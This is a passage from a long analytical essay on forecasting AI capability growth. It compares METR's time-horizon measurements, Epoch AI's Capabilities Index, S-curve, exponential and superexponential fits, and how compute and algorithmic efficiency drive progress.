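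A METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic shape of the success curve doesn't explain the exponential trend, because many other shapes give the same trend. The researcher thinks the trend is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. It also matters that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, since otherwise a single horizon would be a poor summary of their performance.

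The spread of task lengths in a test suite affects models' scores much more than it affects their horizons. Suppose one suite has six tasks, which take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and another has 32 tasks, one for each whole number of hours from 1 to 32. Suppose also that a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

| Horizon | Score on the six tasks | Score on the 32 tasks |
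|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 83% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 100% | 100% |

With the same horizons, the score rises in a straight line on the first suite and doubles at every step on the second. METR's average score looks linear because METR chose tasks whose lengths increase by roughly constant factors, so the straight line doesn't show that METR's exponential is a distortion.

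The data could also have contradicted METR. If models' average scores had stayed at 60% for a year, their horizons would have stalled too. If long tasks had been no harder for AI than short ones, the success curves would have been flat and the horizons meaningless. The critic's calculation shows that, on this suite, a model's horizon adds little information beyond its average score, but it doesn't show that the growth is an illusion.

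### Some doublings are easier than others

Converting ability to hours works only if each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite, using results from 26 AI models.

They first replaced the straight line in METR's success curve with a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It could be steep in some places and flat in others, but it could never fall as human time increased. All the AI models shared the same spline. Their second method was a full item-response model, which gave each task its own difficulty based on its human time, its family and a random remainder.

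Flexible curves can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Keeping each family within one group prevented a method from doing well just because it had been fitted to close variants of the test tasks. Both new methods did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models' results.

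They also found that repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than independent attempts would. Models passed every attempt or failed every attempt at a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on eight different tasks.

Their most important result is that difficulty for AI rises almost steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it levels off. A model that succeeds on half of the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to succeed on half of the 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, even though both steps are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

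The flat region mostly affects the GPT-4 generation. Nguyen and Fithian's new horizon estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same success curves, so the flat region does not explain the rapid growth of 2025 and 2026.

They then plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. Once rescaled to fit the chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from the same item-response model did. METR's chart therefore works well as a chart of ability, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

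This analysis is consistent with METR's conclusion that ability on these software tasks has risen steadily, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. But the doublings do not all represent equal gains in ability. This also matters for METR's newer, longer tasks, because there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate between a day and a month of human time. Even with ability improving at the same pace, horizons could shoot up if difficulty rises slowly over that range, or stall if it rises steeply.

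### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI avoids this problem by leaving human time out. Ho and colleagues, whose method it uses, fitted the following formula to benchmark results:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item-response formula in a different form, but it describes the average score on a whole benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

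For example, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 12%, 49% and 90%. One benchmark can tell models apart only over a limited range of capabilities, so the ECI needs overlapping benchmarks to cover a wider range.

The original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These values are arbitrary, and the index has no maximum. As with METR's horizons, the fit does not use release dates.

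A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68. But Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

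The ECI assumes that all benchmarks have the same basic S-shaped curve, which is one of its weaker points. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* treats a benchmark as a collection of items spread over a range of difficulties, which may contain gaps.

The 2026 paper calls these coverage gaps. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 6, all with a slope of 1. A model's score rises by about 20 percentage points as its ability goes from 0 to 2. It rises by only about 10 points from 2 to 4, because no questions have a difficulty in that range, and by about 20 again from 4 to 6. If we fitted a single S-shaped curve to these scores, we could mistake the gap in the questions for a slowdown in AI progress.

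Using many benchmarks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the assumed curve. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the models in nearly the same order.

### The speed-up since 2024

Growth in the top ECI score has sped up. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

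The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch AI also compared the two using two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. Across 2,000 random resamples of the data, it scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other.

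That is decent evidence but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues had used a related method and found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tried that method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Epoch AI also did not test whether a smooth acceleration would fit the data better than a sudden bend.

Newer data support the faster rate. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, in a series that ended with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the shift to reasoning models, the top scores have risen in a fairly straight line, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than accelerating continuously.

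The 2024 speed-up also appears in METR's horizons, but the two measures are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models. Ho and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models are likely to do especially well. Both measures could therefore show a larger speed-up than a broader set of tasks would.

### Converting points into hours

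When it launched the ECI, Epoch AI noted that a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay that compares AI forecasts with data from inside AI companies, uses the same rule for the horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the calculation is

15 points per year / 5 points per doubling = 3 doublings per year

or one doubling every four months. A rate of 14 points a year gives 4.3 months, and 16 points gives 3.8 months. The rate before April 2024, 8.3 points a year, gives 7.2 months, close to the seven months in METR's first paper.

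This agreement is partly circular, because the 5-point figure comes from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons. But the yearly rate and the change in 2024 come from the benchmark scores.

The conversion itself is approximate. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship between capability and the horizon in minutes:

h = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

It had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. By this formula, the horizon doubles when C rises by 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the published index. At 15 points a year, the horizon would then double every 3.6 months instead of every four.

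The choice of unit affects how large a forecast seems. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, which adds 1.65 units of capability, or three more steps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By the same formula, that gain makes the horizon, measured in human time, about 440 times as long. The second description sounds far more dramatic, but it relies on the further assumption that a relationship fitted to tasks of minutes and hours will hold for tasks that take months.

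### Is human time a sensible unit?

Marcus and Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, argue against making the conversion at all, because the time a task takes a person is not the same as its difficulty. They think highly of METR's tasks but consider the vertical axis of its graph arbitrary. For example, a person takes longer to count the words in a longer passage, but ordinary software has done this almost perfectly for decades. Songwriting also has no obvious place on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some of his songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

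They suggest that someone could assemble two reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. Its time horizon would then be 40 times longer on the second collection than on the first, a difference of more than five doublings.

This objection is convincing as a criticism of the absolute numbers. It is weaker against the trend, because all models face the same tasks and human time predicts difficulty fairly well within software. It is stronger outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own tests of video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly related, and to similar results from Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

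Marcus and Davis also conclude that nobody can use the chart to make meaningful predictions. For METR's own tasks, this was too pessimistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. With a doubling time of 207 days, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about 3.4 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. Growth stayed rapid, as forecast, but the forecast was too low. Marcus and Davis are still right that nobody can use the chart to predict which particular tasks a model will be able to do.

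### Which unit tracks usefulness

Employers pay for human time, which gives it one clear advantage over the other units. Eight hours of work has a price, unlike an ECI score of 155, which has no meaning outside the index.

Even so, a doubled horizon does not necessarily make a model twice as useful. Suppose a firm has six jobs that take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, the same lengths as in the earlier example. Each time the horizon doubles, the model can take on one more job, so the number of jobs grows linearly. The total hours of work in those jobs grow from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, which is close to exponential. Another firm, whose jobs all take three hours, gains only once, when the horizon reaches three hours.

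So usefulness depends on both the model and the mix of jobs, and no single scale can measure it for everyone. The horizon is probably the best of these units for software work, if the test tasks resemble the jobs. *The Real World vs the Graphs* suggests that they often don't. It estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The horizons implied by the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

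## S-curves, exponentials and faster curves fitted to the same data

Whichever unit we choose, the forecast also depends on which curve we fit. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which makes its forecast exponential. Others have fitted nearly the same horizons with S-curves that soon level off, or with superexponential curves that shoot up around 2030. These curves are hard to tell apart on the data they were fitted to, but some of their forecasts for 2026 have already turned out to be poor.

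### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art on its original suite. The oldest was GPT-2 and the newest was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. They fitted this curve to the 50% horizons:

h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here h is the horizon and d is the release date. γ is the ceiling, δ1 sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ2 moves it earlier or later.

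When x is far below zero, σ(x) is almost the same as e^x, so the curve starts out as an exponential. When x is zero, σ(x) is one half, so the horizon is at half its ceiling and the curve is at its inflection point. Before that date the horizon gains more minutes each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains fewer. Percentage growth starts slowing earlier, and by the inflection point it has fallen to half its initial rate.

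Ge and colleagues' best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint came out. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection was far in the future, so they dismissed a near-term plateau. Ge and colleagues still called continued exponential growth plausible and said that the data alone could not rule out either path.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

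The choice of error measure probably explains much of this disagreement. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve with the smallest mean squared error in minutes. METR minimises the squared error in the logarithm of minutes, which depends on how many doublings the curve is off by. The table shows the error on each measure when a curve gives a model half its true horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
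|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0003 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 6 | 1 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 380 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 4,692 | 1 |

When a curve is fitted in minutes, the same percentage miss counts about 750 times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, and GPT-2 has almost no effect. The last few models therefore determine the curve's shape. Their horizons are also the least certain, because they are closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

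The S-curve fits the 2025 models closely but fits earlier models very poorly. It has to double about every three months in its early part to pass near the 2025 models with an inflection in June 2025. That puts GPT-4's horizon at roughly 20 seconds instead of five minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second. The error on GPT-4 adds only 22 squared minutes to the total squared error, as much as missing GPT-5 by under five minutes.

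Forecasters have some reason to give recent models more weight. In 2026 they have little reason to care how well a curve fits GPT-2, and METR's long-run line depends heavily on models that could only do tasks of a few seconds. They can leave out the old models while still fitting the curve on a log scale. METR's fits from later starting years do this, and they show faster growth with no sign of a plateau.

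### The ceiling and the models of 2026

The inflection date also implies a ceiling, which we can compare with later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons on the original suite of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July. A straight line between them gives 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date. If that is half the ceiling, the ceiling is about 3 hours 26 minutes. The fitted curve's typical error was about five minutes, and an error that size at the midpoint would shift the ceiling by only ten minutes.

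Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the fit. Its horizon on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, 40% above the ceiling. METR's interval for it was extremely wide, so noise could still have explained the gap.

The 2026 models are stronger evidence against the single S-curve, which failed within about three months of publication, although METR had changed its task suite by then. When METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, most of the new values fell within the old intervals. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. Even on the generous assumption that the change raised every horizon by half, the curve's ceiling would be a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and only the bottom of its interval, at 5 hours, would fit under that ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview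 reached at least 16 hours that spring.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, and its forecast takes longer to test. They split ability into two parts. Base ability comes from the size of a model and the data it learned from. Reasoning ability comes from the later training behind reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. The horizon is

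h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

where b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. For a model without reasoning r is zero, so only base ability counts. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model, and it greatly increases what a good one can do.

In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this view, progress looked exponential because one technology took over as another slowed. Exponential growth continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time.

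They also proved a result about products of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. Each S-curve grows roughly like e^x before its inflection and is nearly flat well after it. The product of three grows like e^(3x) at first, then e^(2x), then e^x, and then levels off. A chart could look roughly exponential for years while the growth rate was falling in stages.

Measured horizons have instead grown faster, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to under four. The fitted version can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until the first reasoning models appear and then climbs. But the final plateau is an assumption, because any product of S-curves must level off, and the data only help determine when. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

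They compared the fits by each curve's mean squared error in minutes. They also tried replacing the S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials and with splines, which can take almost any smooth shape.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

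This is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it first appears. The single S-curve was bound to do well because it is the only one of the five that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this particular error. They fitted the two-part models to AI systems' successes and failures on individual tasks, and METR's line minimises error in logarithms. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and also because their models have more parameters.

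The last row shows that the ranking means little. The two-part exponential model becomes a plain exponential like METR's when its reasoning term is close to zero. Because it is more flexible, it should fit at least about as well as METR's line, yet its error is more than eight times as large. The difference must come largely from the method of fitting, so the larger error isn't evidence against exponential growth in horizons.

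### Testing the two-part model in November 2026

The two-part model and METR's line gave similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's line kept climbing and the two-part model flattened. The single S-curve predicted flattening a year earlier, but that prediction is not a reason to reject the two-part model.

Its ceiling follows roughly from the dates. On 6 June 2026, reasoning ability was at half its maximum, so it could at most double. Base ability was past its inflection, and so above half its maximum, which left it less than a doubling. The horizon could therefore never reach four times its June 2026 level. A line that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and doubles every 207 days puts that level at just under five hours, so the ceiling is below 20 hours. It is probably nearer ten, because base ability was already 18 months past its inflection and had little left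 to gain.

METR's November update found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information. Forty hours is twice the highest ceiling that the two-part model allows and about four times the likely one. The new suite relies more on estimated human times, and a shift of a factor of two between suites is conceivable, but a factor of four is less plausible. Horizons were also far above the model's forecast before it was due to flatten. Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours when the forecast was still around five.

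METR's old trend line was also too low. At 207 days per doubling, it would have put Astra's time horizon at about six and a half hours. The 2026 horizons are therefore evidence against any curve that continued the average pace of 2019 to 2025, whether or not that curve later levels off.

The general idea of stacked technologies survives because anyone can refit the curves with later inflections or add a third S-curve for whatever came after reasoning. This flexibility makes the idea impossible to refute and of little use for forecasting, unless someone can say in advance when gains from the next technology will level off.

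Ge and colleagues turned the preprint into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The evidence in the abstract is no stronger than before. The abstract repeats that the inflection "has already passed", without announcing a revised fit or new date, and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them.

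### Four curves that fit equally well

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits every curve in the same way, which avoids the problem of different error measures. It uses METR's January 2026 suite, with models up to GPT-5.2, and a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and narrows the range as far as the data allow.

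Like Nguyen and Fithian's, it is an item-response model, in which the horizon doubles with each fixed gain in ability. The reanalysis then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

- A straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon.
- A quadratic curve, which makes the horizon superexponential.
- A power law, which can bend either way.
- An S-curve, which puts a ceiling on ability.

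The S-curve here applies to ability, and therefore to the logarithm of the horizon, so it can follow a long exponential stretch before it bends. Ge and colleagues' curve applies to the horizon in minutes, and it can't follow such a stretch without missing the older models by a wide margin.

All four models fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts each result from all the others, differed by at most about six points. Their projected dates for the horizon reaching one month and 125 years differ much more. The reanalysis connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a fully automated coder. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

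| Shape of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

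The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is just below that interval, which is consistent with either a slightly faster exponential or a curve that bends gently upward.

The tie is less surprising than it sounds, because we can predict a model's result on one task from its results on most of the others without knowing much about the trend. Leave-one-out scores hardly test whether a curve can predict the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. The tie therefore means that the data don't favour any of the four curves, not that all four are equally likely. For instance, the power law was free to bend downwards, but it bent upwards when fitted to the data.

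A METR researcher objected in the comments that the newer suite covers only part of the history, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would best fit the whole period since 2019. But adding the older data did not clearly favor any one curve. Their scores differed by about three points, and none of the smooth curves fit the kink in 2024 well.

The uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because the reanalysis treats human times as exact. The four curves begin to diverge at the longest tasks, and a statistician who works with METR noted that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest. METR had both an estimated and a measured time for some tasks, and the statistician recalled that only about 60% of those estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

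### Curves that reach infinity

A hyperbola is a more extreme kind of superexponential curve:

h = K/(T − t)

Here t is the present date and T is a fixed future date. The horizon doubles each time the time left, T − t, halves. If T is four years away, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The horizon becomes infinite at T.

In early 2025, before most of the recent speed-up, Kwa and colleagues compared their exponential with a hyperbola and a straight line in minutes, and the exponential fitted much better. The Bayesian reanalysis later included a hyperbolic curve and estimated T, the date of its "singularity", but the estimate covered the same range of dates as the prior. METR's chart therefore can't be used to date a "singularity", and a forecast that claims to do so relies on the forecaster's own assumptions for the date.

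Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares a range of curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models. Either a single change of technology or self-reinforcing growth could produce this result. The two would differ only afterwards, when progress would continue steadily at the higher speed in the first case and accelerate further in the second.

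### The case for superexponential growth

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project expect further acceleration. In April 2025 they published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. They give three main reasons to expect horizons to grow superexponentially.

Someone who can do a two-minute programming task may need to learn a great deal before they can do a two-hour one, but someone who can run a project for six months probably needs few new skills to run one for a year. If AI models are similar, later doublings of task length should be easier than earlier ones.

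A skilled person can keep working on a project for years, noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI system at least as good at this as people are would succeed on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI systems ever match people at this, their horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The last part is that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which would shorten the doubling time even if each doubling stayed equally hard.

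An upward bend would make little difference at first. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and doubles in the next 3.6 months. On one path, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months. On the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 7 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months |
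| 125 working years | 45 months | 26 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

Until horizons reach a working month, the two paths differ by less than two weeks. METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely, so it could take well over a year to tell from the data which path fits better.

Of the three parts, the one about skills has some support, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale. But difficulty rises steeply again for longer tasks, and nobody has shown that it flattens out between a week and a year, as it must for the argument to hold.

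The argument from infinity depends on the human baseline. People failed almost half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so a typical tester would also have a finite horizon on METR's scale. An AI system could match that tester without superexponential growth. The argument is stronger for a system that equals the best specialists and has unlimited time, but then it gives little indication of when the upward bend begins, which could be long after the horizons that matter for forecasts about the next few years.

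The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

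The acceleration is hard to see in public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks progress is clearly accelerating, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for public models fits this reading, because it is no shorter than the fastest estimates from January. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

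### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

Critics of AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts this but argues that it doesn't help predict the next few years. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Both trends leveled off, but knowing that they eventually would was not enough to predict when.

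As evidence, he lists S-curves that levelled off too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected birth rates to stop falling in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that growth in new solar installations was about to stop. His leading example is the curve from Ge and colleagues, because the next model released after their analysis landed far above it. This is slightly unfair, since they said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, but the curve did fail as he describes.

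Alexander's list can't show that S-curves usually bend later than predicted, because he picked the failures. One could make an equally long list of exponentials that people extended too far, including the airspeed record. The examples do support his narrower point that a trend doesn't bend just because it looks too steep to the person drawing the chart.

He thinks that a sceptic has two options. One is to model the causes of the trend, such as how many data centres firms can build and how quickly algorithms improve, and to show where existing models of this kind go wrong. The other is to admit ignorance and use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has run for t years, the version he uses gives the chance that it runs for at least s more as

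P = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, and the median is another seven years.

This is a sensible answer to someone who treats the slogan as an argument, but the probability depends on the starting date we choose. Epoch AI dates the current, faster pace of its index to April 2024. By November 2026 that pace had lasted about 2.6 years, and the same formula gives a 43% chance that it ends within two years. Both starting dates are defensible, since we could count either how long AI has been improving quickly or how long it has been improving at the current rate. Lindy's law also doesn't predict what follows a trend, which could end in faster growth as well as in a plateau.

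### How dated forecasts have done

In 2025, the bolder forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found some arguments for very rapid progress that year reasonably compelling. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they implied horizons might reach 8 hours by August. The best model that month, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons passed 8 hours in February 2026, about six months late.

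AI 2027 also forecast faster progress than occurred. On its superexponential curve, models would complete four-hour tasks with 80% success at the end of 2025, according to a comment on tdo's post of GPT-5's results. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes at that success rate, and METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario called for 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario was published, roughly half the required gain.

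The gap in horizons briefly narrowed. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at four hours with 80% success in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. But the line is superexponential, so the gap soon widened again. By late 2026 the scenario had models completing tasks that take people months, while the ECI implied an 80% horizon of only about nine hours. Reaching even one working month would take four more doublings, or about 15 months at the current pace.

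By contrast, AI 2027 may have underestimated the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz considers the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt's earlier expectations had been too high, but he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That was probably too low, since METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3, although the redacted evidence makes this hard to settle.

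The simplest forecasts from spring 2025 were too slow, but they missed by less than AI 2027, which was too fast. Kwa and colleagues' long-run line would have put Astra at about six and a half hours, 2.6 doublings short of a working week. Their 143-day doubling time, fitted to the 2024 models alone, would have put it at about 15 hours, 1.4 doublings short. A plain exponential fitted to recent models therefore did better than the long-run average, the S-curves or the superexponential line, but it was still too low by a factor of nearly three after only a year and a half.

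*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Expanding this training was cheap while it was only a small part of that spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though the forecast could still prove right.

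Several well-known forecasters now think AI progress could soon accelerate sharply. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

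## Growth of the inputs: compute, algorithms and AI's own research work

Companies train each generation of models with more computing power ("compute"), researchers find ways to get more out of it, and AI systems have begun to do part of the research. Curves fitted to release dates relate progress only to time, so they don't show how much these inputs contribute. A factory that doubles its staff and machines every year will roughly double its output without becoming more productive. Exponential growth in AI performance may similarly reflect little more than exponential growth in inputs.

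### What happens if compute growth slows

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute, vary much more. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

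The range is wide because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers infer it by comparing models of different sizes and dates. They attribute any improvement not due to extra compute to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data. The 2024 estimate also came too early to cover reasoning models.

Compute multiplied by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. Suppose a model's time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power a:

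h = k · (C · A)^a

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and k is a constant. Suppose also that compute grows 5× a year, efficiency 3× and the horizon 8×, which means that the horizon doubles every four months. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, so 15^a = 8 and

a = ln 8 / ln 15 ≈ 0.77

A power below 1 means diminishing returns. Doubling effective compute raises the horizon by only 70%, but the horizon still grows exponentially because effective compute does.

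If compute growth falls to 2× a year and efficiency keeps growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 6× a year. The horizon then grows about 4× a year (6^0.77) and doubles every six months instead of every four. The table repeats this calculation for the full range of efficiency estimates. In each row, the exponent a is set to reproduce the four-month doubling time at today's compute growth.

| Yearly efficiency growth | Power a | Doubling time if compute grows 2× a year | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
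|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 0.95 | 6.9 months | 15 months |
| 3× | 0.77 | 6.0 months | 9.9 months |
| 5.3× | 0.63 | 5.6 months | 7.9 months |

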